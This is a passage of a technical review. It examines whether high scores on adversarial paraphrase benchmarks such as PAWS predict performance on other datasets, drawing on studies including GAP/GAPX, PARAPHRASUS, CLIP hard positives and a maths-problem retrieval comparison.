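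A model that compares meanings should easily recognize that identical sentences mean the same thing, even if they aren't paraphrases under Bhagat and Hovy's starting definition, which requires different wording. Chen and colleagues argue that if paraphrase detection is supposed to test whether a model understands meaning, it would be counterproductive to call two identical sentences non-paraphrases and then accept them after a trivial edit. The results of the reversal test, which swaps the order of the two sentences, are harder to dismiss. Training on each pair in both orders only about halved the number of changed answers, and RoBERTa, which rejected fewer than 1% of identical pairs, still changed its answer on about 4.7% of reversed QQP pairs.

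### Changes that leave the meaning alone

Research on matching captions to images went through a similar cycle. On tests with hard negatives, CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, often rated a wrong caption with one word changed above the correct one. Researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on captions of this kind, and its test scores rose.

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, added hard positives, which are captions with a small change that still fit the image. One of their examples is an image of brown grass, for which the models gave these scores:

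| Caption | CLIP | CLIP fine-tuned on hard negatives | CLIP fine-tuned on hard negatives and hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown grass (original) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Blue grass (wrong) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| Chestnut grass (also right) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

Fine-tuning on hard negatives moved "brown" above "blue" in the model's ranking, as intended, but also moved "chestnut" below "blue". The model had apparently learned to score a caption lower when a word was changed, whatever the new word meant.

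When models had to score both correct captions above the wrong one, CLIP's performance across 56,191 images fell by 12.9%, and that of the fine-tuned versions fell by up to 38.7%. Some of this drop is automatic because the new requirement is stricter, and even random scoring would fall from 50% to 33%. But the stricter requirement doesn't explain why the fine-tuned models lost so much more than the original CLIP.

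PAWS is better designed than a training set of only hard negatives, since 44% of its pairs are paraphrases. But it mostly uses different methods to produce changes that preserve the meaning and changes that alter it, and it has few examples of swaps that preserve the meaning. Kamath and colleagues made such swaps by, for example, changing "the crouched cat and the open door" to "the open door and the crouched cat". Zhang and colleagues deleted 99% of pairs like this when building PAWS. A model trained on PAWS may therefore reject reordered lists too often, though neither paper tested that.

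Training on other harmless changes may also not make up for the missing ones. When Kamath and colleagues trained a model on harmless swaps only, it stopped overreacting to swaps but still overreacted to replaced words. Training on harmless replacements had the opposite result. The evidence is indirect because these are image models, but it is another case where training on one kind of change did little for a different kind.

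### Training on paraphrases alone

Zhou and colleagues blame the negatives for poor transfer between paraphrase datasets in general. Two sentences can differ in meaning in endless ways, and each dataset's negatives show only a few of them. Their hypothesis is that a model learns those few ways and is then lost on a dataset whose negatives differ in others, while paraphrases are more alike everywhere. They illustrate it with a negative pair from each of four datasets:

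| Dataset | How the negatives arise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | Questions on a similar topic | Why stool turns yellow / why it comes out as "little balls" (shortened) |
| PAWS | Swapped words | Emma Townshend represented by David Godwin / David Godwin represented by Emma Townshend (shortened) |
| PIT | Posts on a similar topic | That amber alert was getting annoying / Why do I get amber alerts tho |
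| WMT | Bad machine translations | The company changed its ID number / it changed "the name and IDN" (shortened) |

WMT here is a set of 3,793 machine translations into English from a 2017 competition. Each comes with a quality rating and a correct human translation.

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues needed a model that could learn from paraphrases without seeing any non-paraphrases. An ordinary classifier can't do this, because if every training pair is a "yes", it can get a perfect score by always answering "yes". They instead trained BART, a pretrained model that reads one text and writes another, to predict the second sentence of each pair from the first, one word at a time. They trained one copy only on paraphrases and another only on non-paraphrases. Neither copy could do well by always giving the same answer, because each had to predict the words of the second sentence.

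Write P⁺ for the probabilities from the positive model and P⁻ for those from the negative model. For sentences s₁ and s₂, where s₂ has the words w₁ to wₙ, the score is:

S(s₁, s₂) = Σ log P⁺(wᵢ | s₁, w₁…wᵢ₋₁) − Σ log P⁻(wᵢ | s₁, w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

The pair counts as a paraphrase if S is at least 0, which means the second sentence is at least as probable under the positive model as under the negative one. If it is ten times as probable, S is log 10 ≈ 2.3.

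The formula comes from Bayes' rule, but Zhou and colleagues drop the term for how common paraphrases are overall, which they treat as a constant. In practice, they also divide each sum by the length of the sentence, then average the results of predicting the second sentence from the first and the first from the second. This averaging makes the score the same whichever sentence comes first, a symmetry that Chen and colleagues found missing in BERT.

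Because the score is split into two parts, the negative part can be removed. The positive-only model checks only whether the probability of the second sentence, given the first, passes a fixed threshold.

Zhou and colleagues wanted to use the negative model for pairs like those in the training data and ignore it elsewhere. They did this automatically in four steps:

1. A third copy of BART, the distribution model, trains on all the training pairs, positive and negative, and learns to predict the text of a pair from nothing.
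2. It computes the perplexity of each new pair, which is high when the pair's words are unexpected: PP = (Π 1/P(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁))^(1/n), where the n words are now those of both sentences.
3. A smooth curve (a Weibull distribution) fitted to the perplexities of held-back pairs from the same dataset turns the number into a weight λ between 0 and 1. If a new pair is more surprising than 95% of the held-back pairs, λ is about 0.95.
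4. The weight shifts the score from the negative model to a constant C:

S = log P⁺(s₂ | s₁) − (1 − λ) log P⁻(s₂ | s₁) − λC

At λ = 0 this is the original two-part score, and at λ = 1 it is the positive-only model with C as the threshold. The team calls this version GAP. Another version, GAPX, uses an ordinary RoBERTa classifier when λ is below 0.9 and GAP otherwise.

### What happened to models trained on PAWS

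The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained on the 49,401 PAWS pairs. The "two-part model" combines the positive and negative models with equal weight. Always giving the same answer would score up to about 55% on PAWS and about 50% on the other three.

| Model | PAWS | QQP | PIT | WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 63.6 | 63.9 | 62.8 |
| BART as an ordinary classifier | 94.1 | 63.5 | 61.6 | 65.5 |
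| Two-part model | 88.5 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.0 |
| Positive-only model | 77.1 | 70.6 | 70.2 | 76.4 |
| GAPX | 92.7 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 76.4 |

RoBERTa scores 93.6% on one dataset but about 30 points lower on each of the other three, so the 93.6% is a poor measure of its general ability to detect paraphrases.

The positive-only model scored 16.5 points lower than RoBERTa on PAWS but 6 to 14 points higher on the other datasets. So of these two models, the one with the lower PAWS score was the better general detector. GAPX did nearly as well as RoBERTa on PAWS and as well as the positive-only model on the other datasets, because it detected when a pair was unlike PAWS.

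The two-part model combines the same positive model with the negative model. Adding the negative model raises accuracy on PAWS by 11 points but lowers it by 16 to 24 points on the other datasets, almost to chance, so what the negative model learned about PAWS did not transfer.

A likely reason is that positive and negative pairs in PAWS are equally close in wording and topic. Both BART models learn to assign high probability to a near-copy of the first sentence, so subtracting one score from the other cancels out closeness and leaves only the details of word order. On Quora or Twitter pairs, closeness is a large part of what separates paraphrases from non-paraphrases. This also suggests that the positive-only model may mainly measure closeness, which is enough for ordinary datasets but not for PAWS.

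That account is incomplete, though. The positive-only model trained on QQP labelled 69.3% of PAWS pairs correctly, while RoBERTa trained on the same QQP pairs labelled only 46.5% correctly, lower than always answering "no". A model that measured only shared words would have done as badly as RoBERTa. The generator takes word order into account. It also gives lower probabilities to unnatural sentences, which may help it detect word swaps.

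### How far apart the datasets are

These comparisons depend on the datasets really being different. Zhou and colleagues measure the gap between two datasets with RCA*, which Elsahar and Gallé (2019) developed in *To Annotate or Not?* to predict, without labels, how much accuracy a model would lose on new data.

In this method, the first model labels both its own dataset and the other one. The second model learns from the labels on the other dataset, and the control learns from the labels on the first model's dataset. Comparing the second model directly with the first would overstate the loss due to the change of data, because the second model learns from imperfect labels and would do worse even if the two datasets were the same. The control also learns from imperfect labels, so subtracting the second model's score from the control's isolates that loss.

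The values below go with the accuracies of RoBERTa and the positive-only model.

| Trained on | Tested on | RCA* | RoBERTa | Positive-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | PIT | 2.8 | 68.8 | 65.5 |
| PIT | QQP | 3.4 | 74.9 | 71.2 |
| QQP | WMT | 5.5 | 66.9 | 75.6 |
| PIT | WMT | 11.4 | 59.4 | 75.8 |
| PIT | PAWS | 32.4 | 45.5 | 60.9 |
| PAWS | QQP | 33.2 | 63.6 | 70.6 |
| PAWS | PIT | 34.5 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
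| PAWS | WMT | 35.6 | 62.8 | 76.4 |
| QQP | PAWS | 43.7 | 46.5 | 69.3 |

PAWS is far from the other datasets, and the first two rows fit the hypothesis well. QQP and PIT both take their negatives from similar topics, and in transfer between them the ordinary classifier beats the positive-only model. What a model learns from negatives seems to transfer when the target dataset's negatives are of the same kind.

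But the distance is a poor guide to how well a model will do. RoBERTa trained on PAWS did better on WMT than RoBERTa trained on PIT, even though PAWS is three times as far from WMT by this measure. Similarly, in Elsahar and Gallé's experiments on classifying reviews as positive or negative, the relation between distance and lost accuracy depended on the training dataset. RCA* is therefore better at showing that two datasets differ than at predicting how much accuracy a model will lose.

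The detector in GAPX can also fail. When trained on QQP and tested on PAWS, GAPX scored only 54.3%, while GAP scored 69.5%. The second sentence of a PAWS pair is nearly a copy of the first, so it is easy to predict and has low perplexity. The detector may therefore not treat the pair as unusual. GAPX then presumably sent many of these pairs to RoBERTa, the model least able to handle them.

### How much of the loss is a matter of threshold

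The accuracies depend partly on each model's threshold between "yes" and "no", and here the positive-only model had an advantage. Zhou and colleagues set its threshold C by hand for each kind of target dataset, using 1 for PAWS, 3 for QQP and WMT, and 5 for PIT. (These values only make sense as log-probabilities with the minus sign removed, so 3 corresponds to a probability of about 5% per word.) RoBERTa had no such information about the test data.

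Using 10 or 100 labelled pairs from the target dataset to choose C instead changed GAPX's accuracy by about one point on average, so the exact value of C seems to matter little. However, this method also uses information about the target dataset.

The appendix reports AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, again for models trained on PAWS. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase, so random scoring gets 50%.

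| Model | PAWS | QQP | PIT | WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 98.7 | 77.4 | 71.2 | 80.6 |
| BART as an ordinary classifier | 98.2 | 71.7 | 65.0 | 77.6 |
| Two-part model | 95.4 | 56.0 | 55.0 | 50.3 |
| Positive-only model | 84.6 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 84.9 |

Adding the negative model still lowers the positive-only model's scores from respectable to near chance on all three outside datasets, so a bad threshold can't explain the drop.

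RoBERTa's disadvantage mostly disappears when the models are compared by how well they rank pairs, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. It ranks Quora pairs slightly better than the positive-only model does, and is 6 points behind on Twitter and 4 on WMT. Much of its low accuracy therefore came from using a cut-off that suited PAWS but not the other datasets.

RoBERTa trained on PAWS got an AUROC of 77.4% on QQP, fairly close to the 80.0% it got when trained on Twitter pairs, though the PAWS model had about nine times as many training pairs. This suggests that PAWS training teaches something that carries over to ordinary questions, which the model's accuracy of 63.6% understates. RoBERTa trained on QQP itself reached an AUROC of 92.0%, so a better cut-off wouldn't have closed the gap between it and the PAWS model.

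### Weak points in the data

WMT is weaker evidence about paraphrase detection than the other two outside tests, QQP and PIT, because its labels are ratings of translation quality. Zhou and colleagues counted every translation rated above zero as a paraphrase of the correct one, so a clumsy translation with the right meaning can be labeled a non-paraphrase. The positive-only model has its largest accuracy advantage over RoBERTa, 13.6 points, on this dataset, but a text generator may well be good at judging quality because it assigns low probability to clumsy sentences.

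For QQP, the team used only the first 10,000 training pairs, to match the size of the other datasets. This doesn't affect the models trained on PAWS, but it makes those trained on QQP weaker than usual. RoBERTa scored 84.5% on QQP's own test pairs, compared with 91.9% for the best RoBERTa model that Bandel and colleagues trained on the full set. The smaller sample also matters for models' ability to transfer to PAWS, since Tu and colleagues traced much of that ability to 247 unusual pairs in all of QQP, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about seven of them.

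PIT is easier than it could be, because Zhou and colleagues dropped the pairs with middling ratings. They also don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Some of the numbers can't be right as printed. BERT trained on PAWS has a macro F1 of 68.4% on WMT but an accuracy of 57.0%. With two possible answers, macro F1 can at most equal accuracy, which happens when the model's correct answers split evenly between "yes" and "no". The error appears in both the preprint and the published version. Several other entries, including BERT's result on QQP, also have a macro F1 higher than accuracy, though by smaller amounts. This never happens in the results for RoBERTa or the positive-only model, and it happens only once for BART after PAWS training, by 0.1, which rounding could explain. The results for these three models are therefore safer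 to rely on.

### Whether the negatives are really to blame

Shen and Lam (2021), in *Towards Domain-Generalizable Paraphrase Identification by Avoiding the Shortcut Learning*, had proposed a different cause a year earlier. They suspect that models rely on cue words specific to one dataset. Most models compress each sentence pair into a single list of numbers before classifying it. Shen and Lam argue that this lets a model keep the cue words and discard the rest.

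Their remedy was a new final layer that matches each word of one sentence with the words of the other and adds up the mismatches, so that every word affects the score. They trained two older models on three of four datasets (news, Twitter, Quora and computer science definitions) and tested them on the fourth. Half the pairs in each test set were paraphrases.

Without the new layer, accuracy was 57% to 72% on new pairs from the training datasets and 50% to 63% on the dataset left out of training. None of the four datasets is adversarial, so poor transfer is a problem for paraphrase datasets in general, not just PAWS. RoBERTa scored about 63% after training on PAWS, which is no worse than these results, though RoBERTa is a much stronger model.

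The new layer improved accuracy on the left-out dataset every time, by 0.4 to 11.7 points. But it also improved accuracy on the training datasets every time, so it may simply have made the models better overall. Shen and Lam don't identify any cue words or show that the models relied on them, so their results are weaker evidence for their explanation than the two-part model is for Zhou and colleagues' explanation.

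The two explanations are compatible, since cue words could be among the things a model learns from a dataset's negatives, but they suggest different remedies. If cue words are the main problem, a model that has to use every word should transfer well even when trained only on PAWS. If the negatives are the main problem, that model would still need to see other kinds of non-paraphrase, because it can't learn from swapped pairs what two merely related questions look like.

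## A ten-dataset test of a model trained on word-swap pairs

In January 2025, at the computational linguistics conference COLING, Michail and colleagues presented the most direct test of the inference so far. They trained a model on PAWS, checked its score on PAWS-X, and then tested it on nine other datasets. It did badly on most of them, so they looked for the cause by changing its training negatives in one experiment and its training labels in another.

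### Three groups of datasets

The PARAPHRASUS benchmark divides its ten datasets into three "challenges". In the first, a model has to separate paraphrases from non-paraphrases. The second contains only non-paraphrases and the third only paraphrases, so every "yes" in the second and every "no" in the third is an error.

| Challenge | Dataset | Pairs | Contents | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
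| Classify | PAWS-X | 14,000 | Word swaps and back-translations in seven languages | 44% |
| Classify | MRPC | 1,730 | Sentences from online news | 67% |
| Classify | STS-H | 338 | STS pairs rated between 4 and 5, labelled again by hand | 32% |
| Minimise "yes" | SNLI | 6,632 | Inference pairs | 0% |
| Minimise "yes" | ANLI | 798 | Inference pairs written to fool models | 0% |
| Minimise "yes" | XNLI | 16,700 | Inference pairs in five languages | 0% |
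| Minimise "yes" | STS | 706 | Pairs rated 3 or lower for similarity | 0% |
| Minimise "yes" | SICK | 2,305 | Pairs rated 3 or lower for relatedness | 0% |
| Maximise "yes" | TRUE | 167 | Sentences that share one meaning in an annotation manual | 100% |
| Maximise "yes" | SIMP | 600 | News sentences rewritten for different reading levels | 100% |

The three inference datasets come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each pair was already labeled as an entailment, a contradiction or neutral (the second sentence could be true or false given the first). Michail and colleagues kept only the contradictions and neutral pairs. In these pairs the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, so they can't be paraphrases if paraphrase means mutual implication, and they needed no new labels. The first sentence in these datasets is usually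 longer, so the team also added the pairs in reverse order.

They did much the same with the similarity ratings. An STS pair rated 2, such as one sentence about birds flying out of the nest and another about birds flying into it, is clearly not a paraphrase. They left out pairs rated between 3 and 4, where the answer is less certain.

A second advantage of reusing data from other tasks is that memorised labels would help a language model less. The model may have seen SNLI in its training data, but with inference labels.

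How certain these negatives are depends on the definition of paraphrase. In one neutral XNLI pair, the first sentence says that a magazine's cover story reviews research on how babies think, and the second says that it is about how infants make decisions. Bhagat and Hovy might well accept this pair as a quasi-paraphrase. A looser definition may therefore explain some of the errors on the inference sets, but it can't explain errors on outright contradictions or low-rated STS pairs.

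TRUE comes from the guidelines for Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that represents a sentence's meaning as a graph. The guidelines include lists of sentences that should all get the same graph. One list has "The boy desires the girl to believe him" together with a rewording that uses "desire" as a noun and puts "believe" in the passive. Every two sentences in a list form a pair, so a list of five gives ten pairs. The team excluded the parts of the guidelines where sentences with different meanings get the same graph.

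SIMP is more varied but noisier. Its sentences come from news articles that teachers can get in advanced, intermediate and elementary versions, and simplifying a sentence often means leaving something out. A strict model that rejects a pair because of a missing detail gets marked wrong.

### The averaged error

The benchmark's overall score is an average of averages:

overall error = (classify + minimise + maximise) / 3

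Each of the three terms is the unweighted average of the error rates on one challenge's datasets. Michail and colleagues interpret the result as the probability of a wrong answer if someone picks a challenge at random, then a dataset within it, then a pair from that dataset.

The model they trained, XLM-RoBERTa base, made six passes through the English PAWS-Wiki training pairs. With its error rates, the calculation is:

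- **Classify:** (15.2 + 54.1 + 33.4) / 3 = 34.2
- **Minimise:** (32.4 + 7.2 + 26.7 + 46.6 + 37.0) / 5 = 30.0
- **Maximise:** (31.4 + 5.3) / 2 = 18.3
- **Overall:** (34.2 + 30.0 + 18.3) / 3 = 27.5

If all 43,976 pairs were pooled instead, PAWS-X and XNLI would account for 70% of the score. Averaging avoids that but gives the small datasets a lot of weight. One pair in TRUE counts as much as 250 in XNLI, and TRUE's 167 pairs account for a sixth of the averaged score.

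### What the PAWS-trained model got wrong

The table compares the model's error rates with those of the two constant answers, which follow from the label shares. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Trained on PAWS | Always "yes" | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 15.2 | 56 | 44 |
| STS-H | 54.1 | 68 | 32 |
| MRPC | 33.4 | 33 | 67 |
| SNLI | 32.4 | 100 | 0 |
| ANLI | 7.2 | 100 | 0 |
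| XNLI | 26.7 | 100 | 0 |
| STS, rated 3 or lower | 46.6 | 100 | 0 |
| SICK | 37.0 | 100 | 0 |
| TRUE | 31.4 | 0 | 100 |
| SIMP | 5.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 51 | 49 |

The model's overall error of 27.5% is far lower than the error from always answering "yes" or always answering "no", so it learned something that works outside PAWS. But two other datasets also mix paraphrases with non-paraphrases, and the model only matched always answering "yes" on MRPC and did much worse than always answering "no" on STS-H.

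Neither of those results is decisive. MRPC's labels are so loose that a careful, strict reader would also make many errors on it. STS-H consists of borderline pairs, and none of the prompted set-ups in the study beat always answering "no" on it either. Still, the model's answers on STS-H were almost unrelated to the human labels (kappa was about zero), and answering "yes" at random to 62% of the pairs would produce the same error.

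The result on dissimilar STS pairs is harder to excuse. The model labeled 46.6% of them as paraphrases, or about 329 of the 706 pairs that human raters had placed in the lower part of the scale.

It also rejected 31.4% of the pairs in TRUE, which are short and simple. The two results together make a badly placed cut-off an unlikely explanation for the whole failure. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false positives on STS but reject even more of the true paraphrases, and a looser one would do the reverse. (The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that a better cut-off for each dataset would still recover some of the loss.)

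The drop in performance from PAWS to the other tests is also larger than it looks in the table, because the 15.2% error on PAWS is an average over seven languages and the model was trained only on English pairs. Its error was 23.2% in Japanese but 6.15% in English, which is about as good as the RoBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues trained on PAWS. Apart from XNLI, the other datasets are all in English, so 6.15% is the right figure to compare them with. The model labelled 94% of English PAWS pairs correctly, but it classified nearly half of the dissimilar English STS pairs as paraphrases.

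The two kinds of error are also only loosely connected across languages. The error rate on PAWS-X is higher in Chinese than in English (19.0% versus 6.2%), but the false positive rate on XNLI is lower (22.0% versus 27.0%). The model may answer "yes" less often in Chinese. Someone choosing a language for this detector by its PAWS-X score would be misled about false positives.

A model trained to spot tiny differences may accept sentences that differ a lot because it learned to look for shared words that have changed roles. When two sentences share few words, it finds few such changes. The low error on ANLI needs a different explanation, perhaps that one of the two texts there is usually several sentences long, while the two sentences of a PAWS pair have similar lengths. Michail and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

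### Adding unrelated sentences to the training data

Michail and colleagues suspected that the artificial way PAWS was built had taught the model patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Nearly all the pairs in PAWS are close in wording, so the model had also never seen two unrelated sentences labelled "non-paraphrase". To test whether this was the problem, they trained three new models, replacing the second sentence in 25%, 50% or 75% of the non-paraphrase pairs with a random sentence from the training data. The share of paraphrases stayed at 44%.

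The table gives error rates in percent. "All non-paraphrase sets" is the average for the second challenge.

| Negatives replaced | PAWS-X | Dissimilar STS | All non-paraphrase sets | TRUE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 31.4 | 27.5 |
| 25% | 15.1 | 42.6 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| 50% | 15.9 | 58.9 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 27.2 |
| 75% | 18.0 | 85.3 | 69.1 | 5.3 | 36.8 |

Replacing a quarter of the negatives reduced the overall error slightly, by 1.2 points, with the largest improvements on XNLI (5.9 points) and SICK (4.3 points). Replacing half gave nearly the same overall error as replacing none, because a large drop in wrongly rejected paraphrases offset a large rise in false positives.

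The model in the last row saw the most examples of unrelated sentences labelled "non-paraphrase", yet it accepted 85% of the dissimilar STS pairs. A likely reason is that random Wikipedia sentences are too easy to reject because they have nothing in common. With three quarters of the hard negatives gone, 76% of the remaining pairs with similar wording are paraphrases, so accepting any pair on the same topic works for most of the training data. The pairs in STS and SICK usually have something in common, so a model that follows this rule accepts them.

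The experiment therefore counts against the simplest explanation, that the model only needed to see some unrelated sentences. The team didn't try negatives of intermediate difficulty, such as questions on the same topic, sentences with an extra fact, or negations. The other datasets contain these kinds of pair, and training on them might still help.

Adding ordinary paraphrase data to the word-swap pairs is an obvious way to broaden the training. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on both QQP and PAWS can do well on both. But each test set matches part of the training data, and Michail and colleagues didn't try a mixed model on the nine datasets in PARAPHRASUS other than PAWS-X.

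The error on TRUE fell from 31.4% to 5.3%, which suggests that the hard negatives had taught the model to reject rewordings that keep the meaning. Kamath and colleagues found the same effect with image captions, where training on edits that change the meaning made models less likely to accept edits that keep it. The evidence here is weaker, because a model that answers "yes" to any pair on the same topic would also do well on TRUE.

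The PAWS-X results may matter more than the overall error for judging whether a high score shows general ability. The four models' errors on PAWS-X are within three points of one another, but their average false positive rates on the non-paraphrase sets range from 27% to 69%. Someone who saw only the PAWS-X scores would think the models were about equally good. Zhang and colleagues had noticed something similar within PAWS. BERT and DIIN had close scores on PAWS-Wiki, but DIIN was right on 280 of 687 pairs that BERT got wrong.

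### Relabelling the training pairs

The other follow-up tested whether PAWS's labels were to blame. Michail and colleagues had Llama 3 relabel the PAWS training pairs and then trained XLM-RoBERTa on those labels. They used three prompts to ask Llama 3 whether the sentences were "paraphrases", were "semantically equivalent" or expressed the same content. In a fourth version, a pair counted as a paraphrase only if Llama 3 answered "yes" to all three prompts.

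| Source of the labels | Training pairs labelled "yes" | PAWS-X error | All non-paraphrase sets | All paraphrase sets | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PAWS labels | 44% | 15.2 | 30.0 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| All three prompts | 50% | 28.4 | 39.6 | 24.4 | 34.3 |
| "Same content" | 56% | 30.0 | 51.2 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| "Semantically equivalent" | 59% | 34.1 | 62.4 | 14.1 | 39.5 |
| "Paraphrases" | 79% | 45.0 | 79.0 | 13.0 | 46.4 |

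Every new set of labels made the model worse overall. The team had expected an improvement, and they conclude that the original labels are mostly good.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment gives it only modest support. On the English test pairs of PAWS-X, Llama disagreed with the labels 30% to 35% of the time, depending on the prompt. If it did about as badly on the training pairs, the relabelling changed around a third of the labels, and many of the changes were mistakes. A model trained on worse labels should do worse, even if the original labels had problems too.

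The overall error also rises with the share of "yes" labels in every row, so part of the damage may come from teaching the model to answer "yes" more often. That can't explain all of it, because the model trained on the labels that needed all three prompts both had more false positives and rejected more true paraphrases than the original model.

Michail and colleagues looked at a handful of the pairs on which all three prompts contradicted the PAWS label, and thought that some of the labels were wrong. Their example is about artillery:

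- **Original order:** "In 1923, there were 568 wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory"
- **After the swap:** "In 1923, 568 Polish guns were in the inventory of wz. 1902"

PAWS labels this pair a non-paraphrase, and all three prompts produced a "yes". The wz. 1902 is a type of gun. Readers who know this may assume that the second sentence is a clumsy version of the first, since a gun can't own an inventory. Others will take "wz. 1902" for the owner of the guns and say that the meaning has changed. Michail and colleagues lean towards calling the label an error but admit that a very strict reading supports it. The literal reading seems to favour PAWS, because the second sentence does name a different owner. Two sensible people could disagree about this pair without either having misunderstood the words.

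So the experiment rules out Llama's labels as a quick fix. It doesn't show how often PAWS's labels are wrong, or whether their strictness hurts transfer. Having people relabel a sample of the training pairs by a looser standard would test the effect of strictness more directly, because the new labels would be less strict but no less accurate.

After trying both changes, Michail and colleagues say they can't give a definite cause for the poor transfer. Their best guess is that the model overfits to the complicated way PAWS was made, which cancels out anything useful it could have learned.

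### How far to trust the study

The trained model was one small encoder, so the conclusion might not hold for larger ones. Bandel and colleagues found that larger models separated word-swap pairs better after the same training, and a larger model might also transfer better from word-swap pairs to other datasets. But Zhou and colleagues had already found that scores for RoBERTa, BERT and BART dropped sharply between PAWS and other datasets, so the failure doesn't depend on one network or one team's choice of tests.

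Results also varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random seed. To reduce this variation, Michail and colleagues averaged three high-performing checkpoints (saved copies of the model), each from a different seed. They don't report the spread, or which data they used to judge a checkpoint as high-performing. Seed variation could explain the 1.2-point gain from adding easy negatives, but not gaps as large as 6% against 47%.

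The team trained only on PAWS and altered versions of it, never on an ordinary dataset such as QQP. The study therefore shows that a high PAWS score was a poor guide to the model's accuracy on other datasets, but it doesn't show that PAWS is worse to train on than other datasets. Shen and Lam's results suggest that models trained on ordinary paraphrase datasets also transfer badly.

The paper ranks the trained model incorrectly, though the error doesn't affect the argument. In the first version of the preprint, Michail and colleagues wrote that the model came last of seven set-ups, the other six being prompted versions of Llama 3. The second version says it came second to last, but in that version's table two prompted set-ups do worse, at 27.9% and 29.6%, and a third ties with it at 27.5%, so the trained model shares fourth place. The mistake seems to come from arithmetic errors in the first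 version, where two of the overall averages were about three and five points too low for the numbers beside them. Correcting the averages moved those two set-ups down the table, but the "second to last" ranking fits the old averages. The results file that Michail and colleagues released for the published paper agrees with the corrected table.

The same release lets other researchers run any detector on all ten datasets by writing a short function that returns true or false for each pair. It includes settings for Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the one in the paper, but lists results only for the original seven set-ups.

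### A controlled comparison from a neighbouring task

PARAPHRASUS lacks a comparison between two models that differ only in whether their training pairs were made in the same way as the test pairs. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, for the related task of identifying mathematics problems that are the same but worded differently.

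Their target was MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark in which a model has to pick out a rewritten version of a problem from 117,088 documents. A language model wrote the rewritten versions from a fixed prompt. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned the same small embedding model on different training files, each made from the same collection of problems:

- **Benchmark's prompt:** a different company's language model wrote the pairs, using nearly the same prompt as the benchmark.
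- **Unrelated prompt:** a language model rewrote the problems from a prompt that had nothing to do with the benchmark.
- **Computer algebra:** a program changed the formulas and proved that the new problem was equivalent to the old one, with no language model involved.

The first and third files had exactly 6,145 rows each. The second used the same non-matching problems as the third.

They then tested the models on real duplicates, olympiad problems that more than one country had printed in its own booklet. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the right document came first.

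| Training pairs | Benchmark, easy tier | Real duplicates in two languages | Real duplicates in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 8.3 | 84.7 | 62.4 |
| Computer algebra | 17.1 | 56.5 | 51.3 |
| Unrelated prompt | 46.9 | 78.0 | 39.2 |
| Benchmark's prompt | 62.4 | 66.3 | 46.3 |

Using the benchmark's prompt instead of computer algebra raised the benchmark score by 45 points. The advantage shrank to about 10 points on real duplicates in two languages and was not measurable on real duplicates in one language. The original model had by far the lowest benchmark score but the best results on both sets of real duplicates.

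Much of the 45-point gain came from having a language model write the pairs, since the unrelated prompt produced 30 points. The other 15 came only with the benchmark's own prompt, and they didn't carry over to the duplicates in two languages, where the unrelated prompt did better. This is stronger evidence than the PARAPHRASUS result that a test score can come from matching how the test was made, because so little else differed between the models.

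The benchmark's hard tier is closer to PAWS. The right answer is a heavily reworded version of the problem, and the wrong answers include near-misses that differ from the original by a small edit. A model trained on rewrites from the unrelated prompt, without any negatives, scored zero on this tier but did better than the original model on duplicates in two languages. Adding hard negatives to its training raised its hard-tier score to about 10% but lowered its score on those duplicates by 16 points. Zhou and colleagues saw the same trade-off with PAWS when they added a negative model to a positive one.

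The analogy is limited because searching for a matching problem is different from giving a yes-or-no answer about two sentences. All the training pairs were also in English, so some of the loss on duplicates in two languages may come from damage to the model's handling of other languages. The set of duplicates in one language avoids this issue, but its main part has only 125 searches, too few to detect small differences.

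### Using PAWS as an outside test

These results concern models trained on pairs like the test pairs. A defender of the inference could concede that it fails for such models but still use PAWS to test models trained on other data. A good score would then show that a model can handle unfamiliar pairs, and one might hope that it can handle other unfamiliar pairs too.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from one of two inference datasets, SNLI or MNLI. They then tested each model on the inference dataset it wasn't trained on and on six further datasets, including PAWS, which they treated as an inference test.

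The best models from the two families did well on different tests. After training on SNLI, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 scored 69.6% on PAWS, while the 30-billion-parameter OPT scored 49.7%, no better than chance. On SciTail, a set based on science questions, OPT scored 76.8% and OLMo2 only 60.7%. A researcher's choice between the two models would therefore depend on which dataset served as the single outside test.

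Comparing final scores like this has a drawback, since a model that is better at its own task will tend to be better at everything. Boglioni and colleagues therefore saved each model at several points during training. For each point they predicted its score on an outside test from its score on the training task, and recorded how far the real score was above or below the prediction. If a model that usually gets 60% on PAWS at that stage gets 65%, the difference is +5. They then calculated the correlation between these differences for every pair of outside tests:

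ρ = corr(differences on test 1, differences on test 2)

ρ was positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and the same pair could have a positive ρ for one model and a negative ρ for another. Larger models didn't show stronger correlations. If handling unfamiliar data were one general ability, ρ should be positive for most pairs.

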